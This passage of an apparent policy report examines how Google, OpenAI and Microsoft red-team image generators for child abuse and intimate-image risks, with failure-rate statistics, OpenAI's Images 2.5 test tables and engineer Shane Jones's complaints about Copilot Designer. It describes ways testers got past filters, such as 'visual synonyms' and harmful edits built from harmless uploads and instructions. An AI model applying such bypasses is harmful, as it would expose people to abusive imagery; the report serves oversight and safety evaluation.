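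Relative scores can also hide a setback. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 10.4 points better than its predecessor on a text safety test but 3.1 points worse when the request included an image. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers and judged that nearly all the losses were false alarms or not egregious. That may be right, but the company was judging its own model and did not publish the answers.

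For child safety, the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash report that the models met "required launch thresholds" written by expert teams. These thresholds are the closest thing to a pass mark in any of the documents, and they suggest that Google has a written standard that a model can fail. But Google does not publish them, and a model may meet them despite some failures. The cards for Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 don't mention any thresholds.

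### What 700,000 harmless responses would prove

Google does not say how many of the 700,000 responses were harmful or how many were images.

If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that could plausibly produce no failures is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If *n* random trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, meaning that a model with a higher rate would get through all *n* trials without a failure less than one time in twenty.

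For 700,000 trials, the limit is about 4.3 in a million. A model that produced no forbidden images in such a test could still produce up to about 430 in 100 million requests, though the real number could be zero because the rule gives only a ceiling. This limit applies to requests like those in the test, which all try to get forbidden content. Most people who use an image generator don't want such content, so 430 is not a forecast for 100 million ordinary requests.

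The upper limit on the failure rate would rise to about 6.8 in a million with one failure in 700,000 trials, and to about 24 in a million with ten.

The ceiling also depends on how many of the responses were images. If only a tenth were, the ceiling for images would be ten times higher. Reusing prompts can raise it too. If a filter always blocks a certain prompt, running that prompt 37 times gives hardly more information than running it once. In the extreme case, where every response to a given prompt turns out the same way, the 700,000 responses provide no more information than 19,000 trials.

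The table gives the limit under four assumptions, always supposing that there were no failures.

| Assumption | Separate trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Forbidden images in 100 million such requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response was an image and a separate trial | 700,000 | 4.3 in a million | Up to about 430 |
| A tenth of the responses were images | 70,000 | 43 in a million | Up to about 4,300 |
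| Every prompt was for images, but each counts only once | 19,000 | 158 in a million | Up to about 15,800 |
| A tenth of the prompts were for images, and each counts only once | 1,900 | 1,580 in a million | Up to about 158,000 |

The true value probably lies between the extremes, because the same prompt can produce a harmless picture one time and a harmful one another. But the highest limit is more than 350 times the lowest, and both are compatible with Google's published totals.

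Mistakes in judging the responses would raise the limit further. At the pace Ofcom estimated for a team of 12, testing on this scale would take about 40 years, so software must have judged many of Google's responses. If that software missed half of the harmful responses, the limit supported by a test with no detected failures would double.

### When misusers do not behave like the test set

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the requests the model will later receive. Google's staff instead wrote their prompts to target known risks. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the calculation then applies only to requests like the ones they wrote.

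Suppose 99% of abusive requests resemble Google's prompts and never succeed. The other 1% use a method that nobody at Google has thought of, and it works one time in twenty. The overall failure rate would be 1% of 5%, or 500 in a million, which is more than a hundred times the limit from the clean test. At that rate, 100 million abusive requests would produce about 50,000 forbidden images. Running Google's existing prompts another ten million times would not reveal the problem.

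In a random sample, one success has no effect on the next attempt, but an offender who gets a forbidden image can repeat the request and tell others how to do it. A method the testers missed might account for 1% of abusive requests in one month and most of them in the next. But if Google's experts write harder prompts than most offenders do, the test will instead overstate how often ordinary misuse succeeds. The published totals can't show which effect is larger.

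Google DeepMind lists possible deterioration over long conversations among the main risks of Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which Nano Banana Pro is based. Nano Banana Pro can edit a picture over several turns, so a user's tenth request may depend on the previous nine. The total of 700,000 responses doesn't show how many came from long conversations rather than single requests.

Real misuse also involves uploaded pictures. In 2024 Google reported to NCMEC more than 600 instances of someone uploading apparent CSAM to one of its generative AI products as part of a prompt. The company found these by matching uploads with known images, so the figure leaves out any new material. When Google described the 19,000 prompts, it did not say whether they included uploads.

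Police officers can describe methods of offending that a company's test set may lack. They mainly see the offenders who get caught, and a few officers can't establish how common a method is. Their accounts could still help a testing team, because a single credible report of an untested method shows that the test set is incomplete.

Google's testers also had to stay within the law, so some of the 700,000 responses may have come from proxy tests. A low failure rate on those tests is reassuring only if it predicts how the model behaves in the cases they stand in for.

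### What an internal programme gains, and what nobody else can check

Internal testing gives Google advantages that an outside tester would struggle to match. Its staff can test a model throughout training, when a weakness is easier to fix, and keep testing after each repair. They can run hundreds of thousands of trials. If they find a failure, the company can retrain the model or change the filters itself, including the CSAM filters, which customers cannot switch off.

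Google runs software that looks for prompts and uploads seeking abuse material. It could compare these real attempts, which no outside tester has, with its test set to measure how much the tests leave out. Google says it uses intelligence reports to develop its test prompts, but it does not say whether it also uses attempts on its own products. If it doesn't, it is neglecting the best available way to make its tests more representative.

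Outsiders have to take almost all of this on trust. They can't check the number of failures, the share of images, the launch thresholds or the definition of a harmful response, and they don't know whether the child-safety teams have ever delayed a release. The EU's Digital Services Act requires Google to assess the risks of its services, and the company says its 2024 assessment lists testing before launch among its safeguards. This makes the testing known to a wider audience but doesn't show that it works. The published record doesn't suggest that the programme is weak, but it would look much the same whether the programme was mediocre or the best in the industry.

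For other harms, outsiders can test the product. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard asked Nano Banana Pro for images supporting 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands. The model produced images for all 30 claims, and NewsGuard published the result 13 days after the product's release.

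Thirty trials were enough because failures were so common. Since the model complied all 30 times, the rule of three implies that it would comply with at least about 90% of similar requests, provided the 30 were a fair sample. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million requests would take about three million trials without a failure, which few outsiders could afford. NewsGuard also didn't need permission to make pictures of false news stories, but a group that ran the same kind of test with child abuse imagery could face prosecution in many countries.

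## OpenAI: outside experts invited by the developer

Since 2022, OpenAI has recruited outside experts to attack its image generators. It usually gives them access to a product before its public release, and their work ends when the round of testing does. Unlike Google's red teamers for Imagen 4, they are not employees, and most do not come through a testing firm.

### From DALL·E 2 to GPT-4o

OpenAI began inviting outside experts with DALL·E 2, an early model that made pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI said at the time that it chose people with research or professional experience of risks its own staff had already identified. Some only gave advice. Others used a preview of the product, or wrote prompts for OpenAI to run in bulk so that they didn't have to look at the results.

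The testers found that they could get past the defences against sexually explicit pictures by using innocent descriptions of things that look like forbidden ones. Ahmad and colleagues call these descriptions "visual synonyms" in their paper on OpenAI's programme. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system, but the paper gives no success rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

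DALL·E 2 also offered inpainting, in which the user marks part of a picture and the model repaints it. Ahmad and colleagues cite it as an example of where outside testers were especially useful. The feature was so new that no reliable benchmark existed, and it wasn't yet clear what a good one would measure.

OpenAI's red teaming priorities for DALL·E 3 were misleading images and bias in how the model depicted people. Neither topic covers sexual images of children or of real people, although the testers may have examined those too. Microsoft later built its own product on the model.

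The next big change came in March 2025 with GPT-4o's image generator, which can produce photorealistic pictures, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The testers came from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, its standing pool of specialists, and from Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. OpenAI then turned thousands of the testers' conversations with the model into automated tests.

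### How a round of outside testing works

OpenAI's staff first ask who might use the new model to harm whom, and how. The answers determine whom they invite. GPT-4, which writes text, required scientists and cybersecurity experts, whereas an image model requires people who understand how pictures deceive or degrade. Ahmad and colleagues add that the right mix of ages, countries and languages also varies between models. This matters for sexual images because a picture that looks harmless to a tester in California may humiliate the person it shows if they live elsewhere.

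OpenAI then decides which version the experts will get, from a raw model to the product already on sale. A raw model is often awkward to use, so a tester who fails to get a forbidden picture out of it may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. The nearly finished product has its filters but may lack the monitoring used to catch and ban people who misuse it. A tester can then repeat a request a hundred times, while a customer might be banned after the third attempt. The test would therefore overstate the danger from that customer, though by less if the customer opens new accounts, as OpenAI reports some banned users try to do.

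How testers access the model affects what they find. OpenAI has given them access through an API, the consumer product, and purpose-built interfaces that show several outputs from one prompt side by side. These interfaces suit image models well because the same prompt may produce four harmless pictures and then a harmful one.

When a model is unfamiliar, OpenAI often gives testers loose instructions and lets them explore as they like. In more structured rounds, it tells them which harms to test, what kind of misuser to imitate and how to present the results. This makes the results easier to compare, but a tester working through a list is less likely to notice a danger that isn't on it. Red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's own voice, a problem few people would have thought to list.

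Testers record the prompt, the output and its severity, usually along with the type of harm and often the reason for the severity rating. The reason later helps OpenAI staff who never met the tester decide whether an image counts as a failure.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a result from an early version may be useless once the model has gained new abilities or safeguards. They also recognise that the work can harm testers, who have to imagine abuse and look at the model's output. An expert who leaves after a few weeks may have less support than a permanent employee if distress comes later.

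### Turning a discovery into a repeatable test

One successful attack on a version of a model gives OpenAI good reason to fix something, but it does not show how often that version fails. To measure that, OpenAI can use software to generate many variations on the experts' prompts and run the whole set on each new version. If the failure rate rises, a weakness that OpenAI thought it had fixed may have returned.

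When OpenAI reuses the experts' requests, a specialist who spent two weeks on a model in 2025 can still affect the tests in 2026 without being paid again or seeing another disturbing image. Reuse also lets OpenAI compare versions fairly, because each is tested with the same requests.

The conversion loses some of the original work. Conversations are harder to replay than single prompts because a tester's fifth message may respond to what the old model did after the fourth. If the new model does something else, the replay tests a conversation that no real person would have with it. The tests also miss whatever the experts did not think of, and the scores become meaningless if the developer trains its safeguards on the same prompts.

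### The test of Images 2.5

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, describes a model that can search the web as it works and make several pictures from one prompt. OpenAI lists similar safeguards for Images 2.5, released that September, but the later card adds a check that considers the request and the upload together to catch malicious edits. For example, a holiday photo and an editing instruction may each be harmless alone but can produce NCII when combined.

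OpenAI ran the same adversarial prompts on two versions of Images 2.5 (the main model, Sunburst, and its sibling, Flare) and on Images 2.0 as the baseline. For each system, the table gives the percentages of harmless pictures, blocked attempts and forbidden pictures that would have reached the user, in that order.

| Type of prompt | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
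| All prompts | 77.0 / 21.9 / 1.09 | 79.4 / 19.2 / 1.41 | 75.2 / 23.1 / 1.64 |
| Sexual | 10.4 / 89.1 / 0.52 | 14.5 / 84.5 / 1.04 | 10.4 / 87.6 / 2.07 |
| Hate | 87.7 / 11.9 / 0.36 | 89.5 / 10.1 / 0.36 | 82.7 / 16.9 / 0.36 |
| Violence or gore | 83.1 / 16.3 / 0.64 | 85.9 / 12.2 / 1.93 | 81.6 / 16.5 / 1.93 |
| Extremism | 84.6 / 15.4 / 0.00 | 84.6 / 15.4 / 0.00 | 76.9 / 20.5 / 2.56 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 / 22.3 / 1.13 | 78.9 / 20.0 / 1.13 | 76.2 / 22.3 / 1.51 |
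| Political | 90.4 / 9.2 / 0.35 | 90.8 / 8.5 / 0.71 | 89.4 / 9.6 / 1.06 |
| Abuse | 72.9 / 25.4 / 1.69 | 76.3 / 21.2 / 2.54 | 75.4 / 22.0 / 2.54 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 / 10.2 / 2.86 | 87.3 / 9.4 / 3.27 | 87.8 / 9.8 / 2.45 |
| Other | 74.5 / 23.9 / 1.64 | 77.9 / 20.6 / 1.53 | 72.3 / 25.6 / 2.08 |

In every category except sexual content, most prompts led to a harmless picture. Only about one in ten sexual prompts did, so protection in that category depends almost entirely on blocking.

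OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the smallest sets that fit its percentages total roughly 3,100 prompts, just over 900 of them in the "other" category. If the sets are that small, Sunburst failed on one of 193 sexual prompts, Flare on two and Images 2.0 on four.

Sunburst failed once and Images 2.0 failed four times, but these numbers are too small to show that Sunburst is safer. OpenAI compared the systems using a statistical test that counts only the prompts on which their results differed. If the systems were equally good, each of those prompts would be as likely to favour one as the other. If Images 2.0 failed on three prompts that Sunburst handled correctly, and the reverse never happened, the difference could easily be luck, because three prompts would all favour the same system one time in four by chance. At least six prompts would have to favour one system, with none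 favouring the other, for the result to pass the usual threshold of one in twenty.

OpenAI describes Images 2.5 as generally on a par with its predecessor or better, and dismisses the small setbacks as statistically insignificant. That is fair, but the improvements in the figures for forbidden images shown to the user are also statistically insignificant in every category.

The published failure rate of 0.52% is also imprecise because it rests on a single failure in 193. With 95% confidence, the true rate for similar prompts is below about 2.4%, more than four times the published figure. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with its products. If they sent one request like those in the sexual category for every million images, that would be 4,000 requests a week, of which about 21 would succeed at the published rate and nearly 100 at the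 upper limit. One in a million is an assumption, and OpenAI cautions that its test prompts do not reflect how often such requests arise in real use.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply only to the models and safeguards it evaluated. The findings are already dated because Images 2.6, released on 4 November 2026, can animate pictures.

The Images 2.5 card also reports a test of whether the models could give dangerous help with biology or hacking. OpenAI had them write their working and a final answer as text inside an image, then graded the answer. Neither model reached the capability level OpenAI calls High, but the company applied safeguards suited to that level for biology anyway. OpenAI therefore has a named threshold for biological risk, with known consequences for a model that crosses it. The card sets no comparable limit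 for sexual images, so a reader can't tell what failure rate would have delayed the release.

The Images 2.5 card doesn't mention any outside testers. It has no section on red teaming, unlike OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video generator. Invited experts may have supplied prompts or advice for Images 2.5, but the published results come from an automated evaluation that OpenAI designed and ran itself.

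### Who tests for child safety

OpenAI says US law forbids red teaming with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, so neither employees nor invited experts can run the most direct test. OpenAI has supported a New York bill that it says would give clear legal protection to responsible efforts to detect and prevent such material.

The child-safety work that OpenAI describes is mostly internal. Its own specialists help refine the safeguards, and trained staff review conversations that a classifier has flagged for possible abuse. These reviewers learn, for example, that some offenders upload abuse images and ask for detailed descriptions of them, or include them in a sexual role-play. But this is monitoring, which begins only after someone has tried to misuse the product, whereas red teaming is supposed to find weaknesses before that happens.

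Ahmad and colleagues note that a company may need to rely on internal testers when legal considerations make outside testing impractical. Child safety is a likely example. An OpenAI manager has endorsed Thorn's red teaming service, which suggests that the charity may have done some testing for the company, but the endorsement doesn't show which models Thorn tested, if any, or what it found.

Invited experts could lawfully contribute to evaluations concerning minors through proxy tests, but OpenAI publishes no results from its additional evaluations of this kind for Images 2.5 and doesn't name the people who designed them. Its record with outside experts is therefore decent evidence that it looks for weaknesses in general, but weak evidence that it looks for those involving child abuse imagery.

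### A detector tested on real abuse images

Thorn suggests having a classifier score a generator's outputs, but this works only if the classifier is good. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new CSAM classifier on 16 November 2026, and the company offers it free to vetted organisations. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which is unusual for this kind of software.

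Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that NCMEC made it possible to train and evaluate OpenAI's classifier on restricted data from past cases. No image generator can lawfully undergo such a test. They welcome the card and hope other developers will follow, since most such tools have no public performance figures.

The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If a developer relied on the classifier alone to count its generator's failures in live use, the count would be too low for every group and least accurate for Black children. A change that made the generator produce more abuse images of Black children and fewer of white children could then look like a safety improvement.

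Early partners also tested the classifier. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that, in tests by OpenAI and its partners, images flagged by the new tool were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing one. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* attributes the same result to OpenAI's internal evaluations and adds that the new classifier could flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Both findings describe the same improvement, since finding the same number of abusive images among 48% fewer flagged images raises the share that are abusive by a factor of 1.9. It is unclear how much the partners confirmed for themselves.

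El Observador reports that when OpenAI tried the classifier on images from its live products, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the alerts as previously unknown CSAM. They did not confirm the other 28%, so a person still has to check flagged images before the company can count them as failures or report a user.

### How free the invited experts are

OpenAI chooses the experts, decides which version they will test and sets the first list of risks. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the experts then help narrow or broaden that list, and in some rounds they can explore freely. This gives them more control over the scope than a firm whose contract fixes every category in advance.

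OpenAI also promised to pay members of its Red Teaming Network, which it set up in 2023, for the projects they joined. Members could still publish their own research, but OpenAI warned that projects often involved non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely. A member could therefore publish a paper on image models in general but be unable to reveal that a particular product had failed a test.

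The company largely decides what the public learns about the testing. Ahmad and colleagues list things that a developer "might choose to disclose", including the versions tested, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples that influenced decisions. The Images 2.5 card discloses little of this.

The outside experts can warn OpenAI against a release and try to persuade it to stop, but OpenAI makes the decision. The DALL·E 2 testers evidently persuaded it to repair the defences before going ahead. If OpenAI had judged the weakness tolerable, a confidentiality agreement could have prevented the testers from telling anyone.

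### The case for choosing one's own critics

OpenAI has sensible reasons for inviting selected testers instead of opening testing to everyone. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and a working attack on it could help offenders if it leaked. The company also needs specific expertise at specific times, and a specialist in image-based abuse may not want to join a technology firm. Inviting such a specialist for a few weeks lets OpenAI apply their knowledge to the product before launch, when it is most useful.

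Ahmad and colleagues also claim, less convincingly, that independent experts strengthen trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. It helps that the experts, unlike employees, have no stake in the launch. But OpenAI picks them, and anyone who enjoys the work, the fee or the early access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. There is no public evidence that OpenAI drops testers who are too critical, but outsiders couldn't tell if it did, because they don't know whom the company considered and passed over or what the people it invited reported.

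Uninvited critics can have trouble getting a response. According to MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, the British security firm Mindgard reported image failures to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply, but OpenAI did more after the BBC contacted it.

OpenAI could answer much of the objection and still control access. Most of the reasons for secrecy weaken once a product is on sale and the company has fixed the faults, so OpenAI could then let the experts describe, in their own words, which version they tested, which harms they looked for and whether the company fixed what they found.

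## Microsoft: a central red team and an engineer's public complaint

Microsoft has a permanent group, the AI Red Team, that tests products for teams across the company, whereas OpenAI recruits outside experts for a round of testing. Microsoft set up the AI Red Team in 2018 to look for security holes and for ways to fool the machine-learning systems of the time. The team now also tests whether generative AI will produce harmful content, and its list of harms includes child abuse material.

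### One team for many products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers the work of Microsoft's red team up to October 2024. By then the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, including both standalone models and finished applications with a model inside. All 26 authors worked at Microsoft. They don't give the team's size, but they say it calls on subject specialists when its own members can't judge an output, for instance in medicine.

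The pace has risen since. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports 67 operations in 2024, when the team also researched models that turn one image into another. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 100 in 2025. Microsoft also carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The two periods only partly overlap, and one operation can cover several products, but the figures suggest roughly one operation for every 25 reviews. The central team can't test everything, so its choice of targets matters a lot.

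According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team starts from possible real-world harms and works back to the ways someone might cause them. It considers what a system can do and where people will use it. A language model needs closer attention when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. By the same reasoning, an image tool that edits uploaded photos needs more testing for NCII than one that accepts only text.

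The testers imitate ordinary users as well as malicious ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it, because that user never asked for it. They also say that most safety research overlooks such accidents.

The red team looks for new kinds of failure and fits its tests to a particular product. Other Microsoft teams do the benchmarking, running fixed sets of prompts through different models to compare them, and product teams fix the failures. The red team's own software, PyRIT, can repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it succeeds.

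The paper's one example of testing an image generator concerns gender bias. The team wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures are enough to reveal a strong stereotype, because it will appear in a large share of them, but far too few to test for a rare and severe failure.

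### Child safety and Microsoft's own image models

Microsoft answered Thorn only with links, so its account of child-safety testing comes from its own documents. Microsoft says in *Addressing AI and child sexual exploitation and abuse risks* that it uses data from past incidents to stress-test the classifiers that screen prompts and images. This disclosure is useful because Google has not said whether it does the same with misuse of its own products. But the tests cover the classifiers, not the model that generates the images, and Microsoft gives no failure rates for either. It adds that legal constraints prevent some red teaming in this area and that it is discussing the problem with policymakers.

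The company has published more about the image models it builds itself. PetaPixel's *Microsoft’s Says Its First AI Image Generator Delivers Excellent Photorealism* (2025) describes MAI-Image-1 as Microsoft's first text-to-image generator developed entirely in-house. According to Microsoft's 2026 report, the developers first ran the model without outer safeguards and found that it could produce some harmful images. They then switched on the filters, tested them with their own adversarial prompts and a public benchmark, and added detectors for cases the filters had handled poorly.

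The last step was a child-safety review. The team reports one minor risk: the model might draw children when a prompt only implied them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". Microsoft made the filters more sensitive and accepted that they would block some harmless pictures. This is one of the few published cases in which a company describes a child-safety finding, the fix and the fix's downside for ordinary users.

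For the next model, MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 generated images by hand. They found very few that might be harmful, and those were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft says its safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children. The company rated the model's risk as low.

This is hard to interpret because Microsoft doesn't say how many of the prompts sought such content. If all 2,000 did and none succeeded, the failure rate for similar prompts would be below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. But the images came from private benchmarking, which may have consisted largely of ordinary requests. Microsoft also doesn't say whether the system blocked the requests or the finished pictures. If it blocked finished pictures, the model could draw them and only the filter kept them from users.

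The AI Red Team also tested MAI-Image-2. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), the team ran several rounds of tests across eight categories of harm, before and after repairs, with help from subject experts. The number of findings "decreased significantly", and those that remained generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce. Microsoft doesn't name the eight categories or give the number of findings at either stage.

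Microsoft has published less about later models. The *MAI-Image-2e Model Card*, which covers a faster version, refers readers to the MAI-Image-2 card for its safety evaluation. The *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) and *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026) describe the red teaming in nearly identical words and omit the results. The *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), from September, has only a short paragraph on red teaming.

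| Model | What is new | Testing described | Result given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2 | Better image quality | AI Red Team, several rounds, eight harm categories | Fewer findings after repairs; no counts |
| MAI-Image-2e | Faster and more efficient | Refers to the MAI-Image-2 card | None of its own |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | Edits uploaded pictures | Red teams, several rounds, "multiple" harm categories | None |
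| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | Another editing model | As for MAI-Image-2.5 | None |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Larger images | Adversarial scenarios; no team named | "Broadly consistent" with the version before |

The comparison for MAI-Image-2.6 has little meaning for an outsider, because Microsoft published no results for the 2.5 models that came before it.

Microsoft's reporting became less detailed just as the risk of NCII rose. Microsoft put MAI-Image-2.5 into OneDrive Photos, where people edit personal pictures that often show friends, relatives and former partners. The card lists nudity and depictions of public figures among the common risks but doesn't mention intimate images of private people. It also gives the training dates as "April 17, 2026 – Ongoing", although Microsoft released the model on 2 June. The red team may therefore have tested a checkpoint that Microsoft has since replaced.

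### What Shane Jones reported

Before it had image models of its own, Microsoft offered the public Copilot Designer, which made pictures from written prompts using OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The best-known critic of the tool's safety was Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024), his job involved AI products for retail customers. He wasn't acting for the AI Red Team when he tested Copilot Designer, and *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), a set of his letters, calls the testing his personal research and red teaming.

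On 1 December 2023 Jones told his managers that he had found a way past some of DALL·E 3's safeguards. They asked him to file a report in Microsoft's internal security system. GeekWire, a technology news site, quotes the reply he says he got that day, in which Microsoft told him the problem didn't seem to affect its network or user accounts, suggested he try OpenAI's website, and closed the case. Jones wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and got no reply.

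On 14 December Jones published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. He told Microsoft about the letter, and his manager soon told him that the legal department demanded he delete it. He deleted it, but he says the lawyers never explained the demand or spoke to him directly, though he asked repeatedly.

Jones also kept testing and found that Copilot Designer sometimes added sexualised women to pictures even when the prompt was innocent. It would also draw teenagers with assault rifles, although he credited it with catching most scenes of widespread gun violence and blood. His letters don't report that he produced CSAM or sexual images of real people.

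In January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a group that used Microsoft's image tool, among others, but GeekWire noted that their origin was unclear. Microsoft said it was investigating and had strengthened its safety systems out of caution. On 30 January, Jones wrote to two US senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington state, describing the images as the kind of abuse he had warned about.

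In February he called for Copilot Designer's temporary withdrawal in an internal post that drew more than 70,000 views. He also met the managers responsible for the product and, separately, staff of a Senate committee. On 6 March he wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

Jones asked the FTC only to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers, about the product's risks and to work with companies on clearer disclosure. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool, and when it would not, he proposed adding warnings and raising the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He asked the board committee for independent inquiries into the legal department's conduct, the decision to keep marketing the product, and the company's channels for reporting AI problems.

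### How Microsoft and OpenAI answered

Microsoft told GeekWire in January that it had investigated the technique Jones reported and confirmed that the technique did not get past the safety filters in any of its image products. Microsoft said it had encouraged Jones to use OpenAI's reporting channels because his report concerned an OpenAI product, and that one of its senior product leaders had also passed his feedback to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had investigated immediately and found that the technique did not get past the filters in its own systems either.

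O'Brien (2024) reports in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Microsoft thanked Jones in March for testing its technology and said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels". Roth's article for The Verge, *Microsoft AI engineer warns FTC about Copilot Designer safety concerns*, reports a fuller statement in which the company said it had also arranged meetings for him with product leaders and the Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's AI policies.

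Microsoft had sound reasons to prefer internal reporting, which lets engineers reproduce a fault before the public hears of it and makes an unrepaired weakness harder to exploit. However, Jones had used the internal system first, and his LinkedIn letter didn't explain how the technique worked. The internal channel failed him because its staff handled attacks on Microsoft's network, not harmful images produced by a model. Jones makes a similar complaint about the Office of Responsible AI. He says its reporting address reached five employees and issued no tracking numbers. He also says a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him in a private conversation that the office didn't forward reports to the product team.

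Nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked whether the December technique worked. It may have worked in one product and failed in others, or the safeguards may have changed before the companies tried it. Their denials don't address Jones's later complaint that innocent prompts can produce sexualised pictures, because a user who gets one that way hasn't bypassed anything. OpenAI had acknowledged this tendency in an early version of DALL·E 3 in its October 2023 system card. Jones quoted the card to Microsoft's board and the FTC.

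### When one company's model is inside another's product

Jones told O'Brien that the core problem was OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT users wouldn't get the same harmful pictures from it because the two companies had added different safeguards. If he was right, OpenAI's tests of DALL·E 3, including those by its invited experts, could have gone well in ChatGPT while Microsoft's customers still received the images. Copilot Designer needs to be tested with its own filters on, even if the bare model and ChatGPT have already been tested.

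The two companies also had different remedies. OpenAI could retrain the model or clean its training data, while Microsoft could add filters, warn users, change the age rating or take the tool down. Both companies therefore need a report of any fault in such a product, and each should keep its own case open until it has decided what to do. Microsoft's security staff instead referred Jones to OpenAI and closed their case. By Microsoft's account, a senior manager did pass on his feedback, but Jones says he got no reply from OpenAI before he went public.

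Microsoft accepts some responsibility for models made elsewhere. In its document on child exploitation, Microsoft says it may remove or disable a third-party model it hosts if the model produces unsafe output, and that it shares lessons with OpenAI. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) adds that its pre-release reviews covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which business customers use OpenAI's models. Both companies therefore examine these models, which is a gain provided each learns what the other found.

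Microsoft is the supplier of the MAI models. It sells access to them through Foundry, its platform for developers, who use them to build their own products. Microsoft says it added stricter filtering of imagery involving children before it offered MAI-Image-2 on Foundry. It can't know every product that will use the model, so its customers need to test those products too.

### Finding a fault and stopping a release

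Jones could find faults and report them, but he couldn't withdraw or delay anything. The official red team doesn't seem to have that power either, since Bullwinkel and colleagues state that it is "tasked only with identifying risks". In the MAI-Image-2 tests, the team passed its findings to the developers, who made repairs and sent back an updated model for another round of testing.

Microsoft released that model to the public on 19 March 2026, a day after the date on the card in which it acknowledges remaining findings. Somebody must have judged those findings acceptable, but Microsoft doesn't say who or by what standard. In its 2026 report, Microsoft says that "assessment teams" examined the results at every release checkpoint, but not whether those teams could refuse a release. Google at least names the council that decides on a release, though it gives no example of a refusal.

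Elsewhere in the same report, Microsoft says that the staff who run a customer-service chatbot on its website test it for safety and accuracy, and halt deployment if it misses the required quality. The account of the image models includes no such rule, although they could cause much worse harm than a chatbot's wrong answers to customers.

Giving red teamers a veto has drawbacks. Because they spend their days looking for failures, they may give too little weight to a product's benefits, and a product team that fears a veto may try to narrow what they test. But if the product team decides alone, the people who most want to launch are judging whether the launch is safe. A reasonable compromise would let the red team send a serious finding to a decision-maker outside the product team, who would have to accept the risk in writing or delay the release. Microsoft may already have such a procedure,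 since an executive council oversees its AI programme, but its published documents don't describe one for image models.

A company can also withdraw part of a product after launch. In February 2024, while Jones was pressing Microsoft to act, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after an outcry over its historical pictures. Jones cited this to Microsoft's board as a faster response than Microsoft's. The comparison is imperfect because Google was reacting to a public scandal, while Microsoft was reacting to one employee's warnings.

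### What changed afterwards

Microsoft made quick but narrow changes after the publicity. The Decoder (2024) reports that Copilot Designer began refusing some of the requests Jones had complained about, including those for children with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. It still produced violent car-crash scenes and copyrighted Disney characters. Blocking particular prompts stops people from repeating a published example, but it does little to stop a model from adding sexual content nobody asked for. Microsoft said it constantly monitors and adjusts its filters, so some of the changes might have happened without Jones's complaint.

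The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter and declined to comment further. It does not appear to have announced any action over Copilot Designer since. This apparent inaction does not show that the product was safe, because an agency can drop a matter for many reasons and Jones had asked for public education rather than a penalty.

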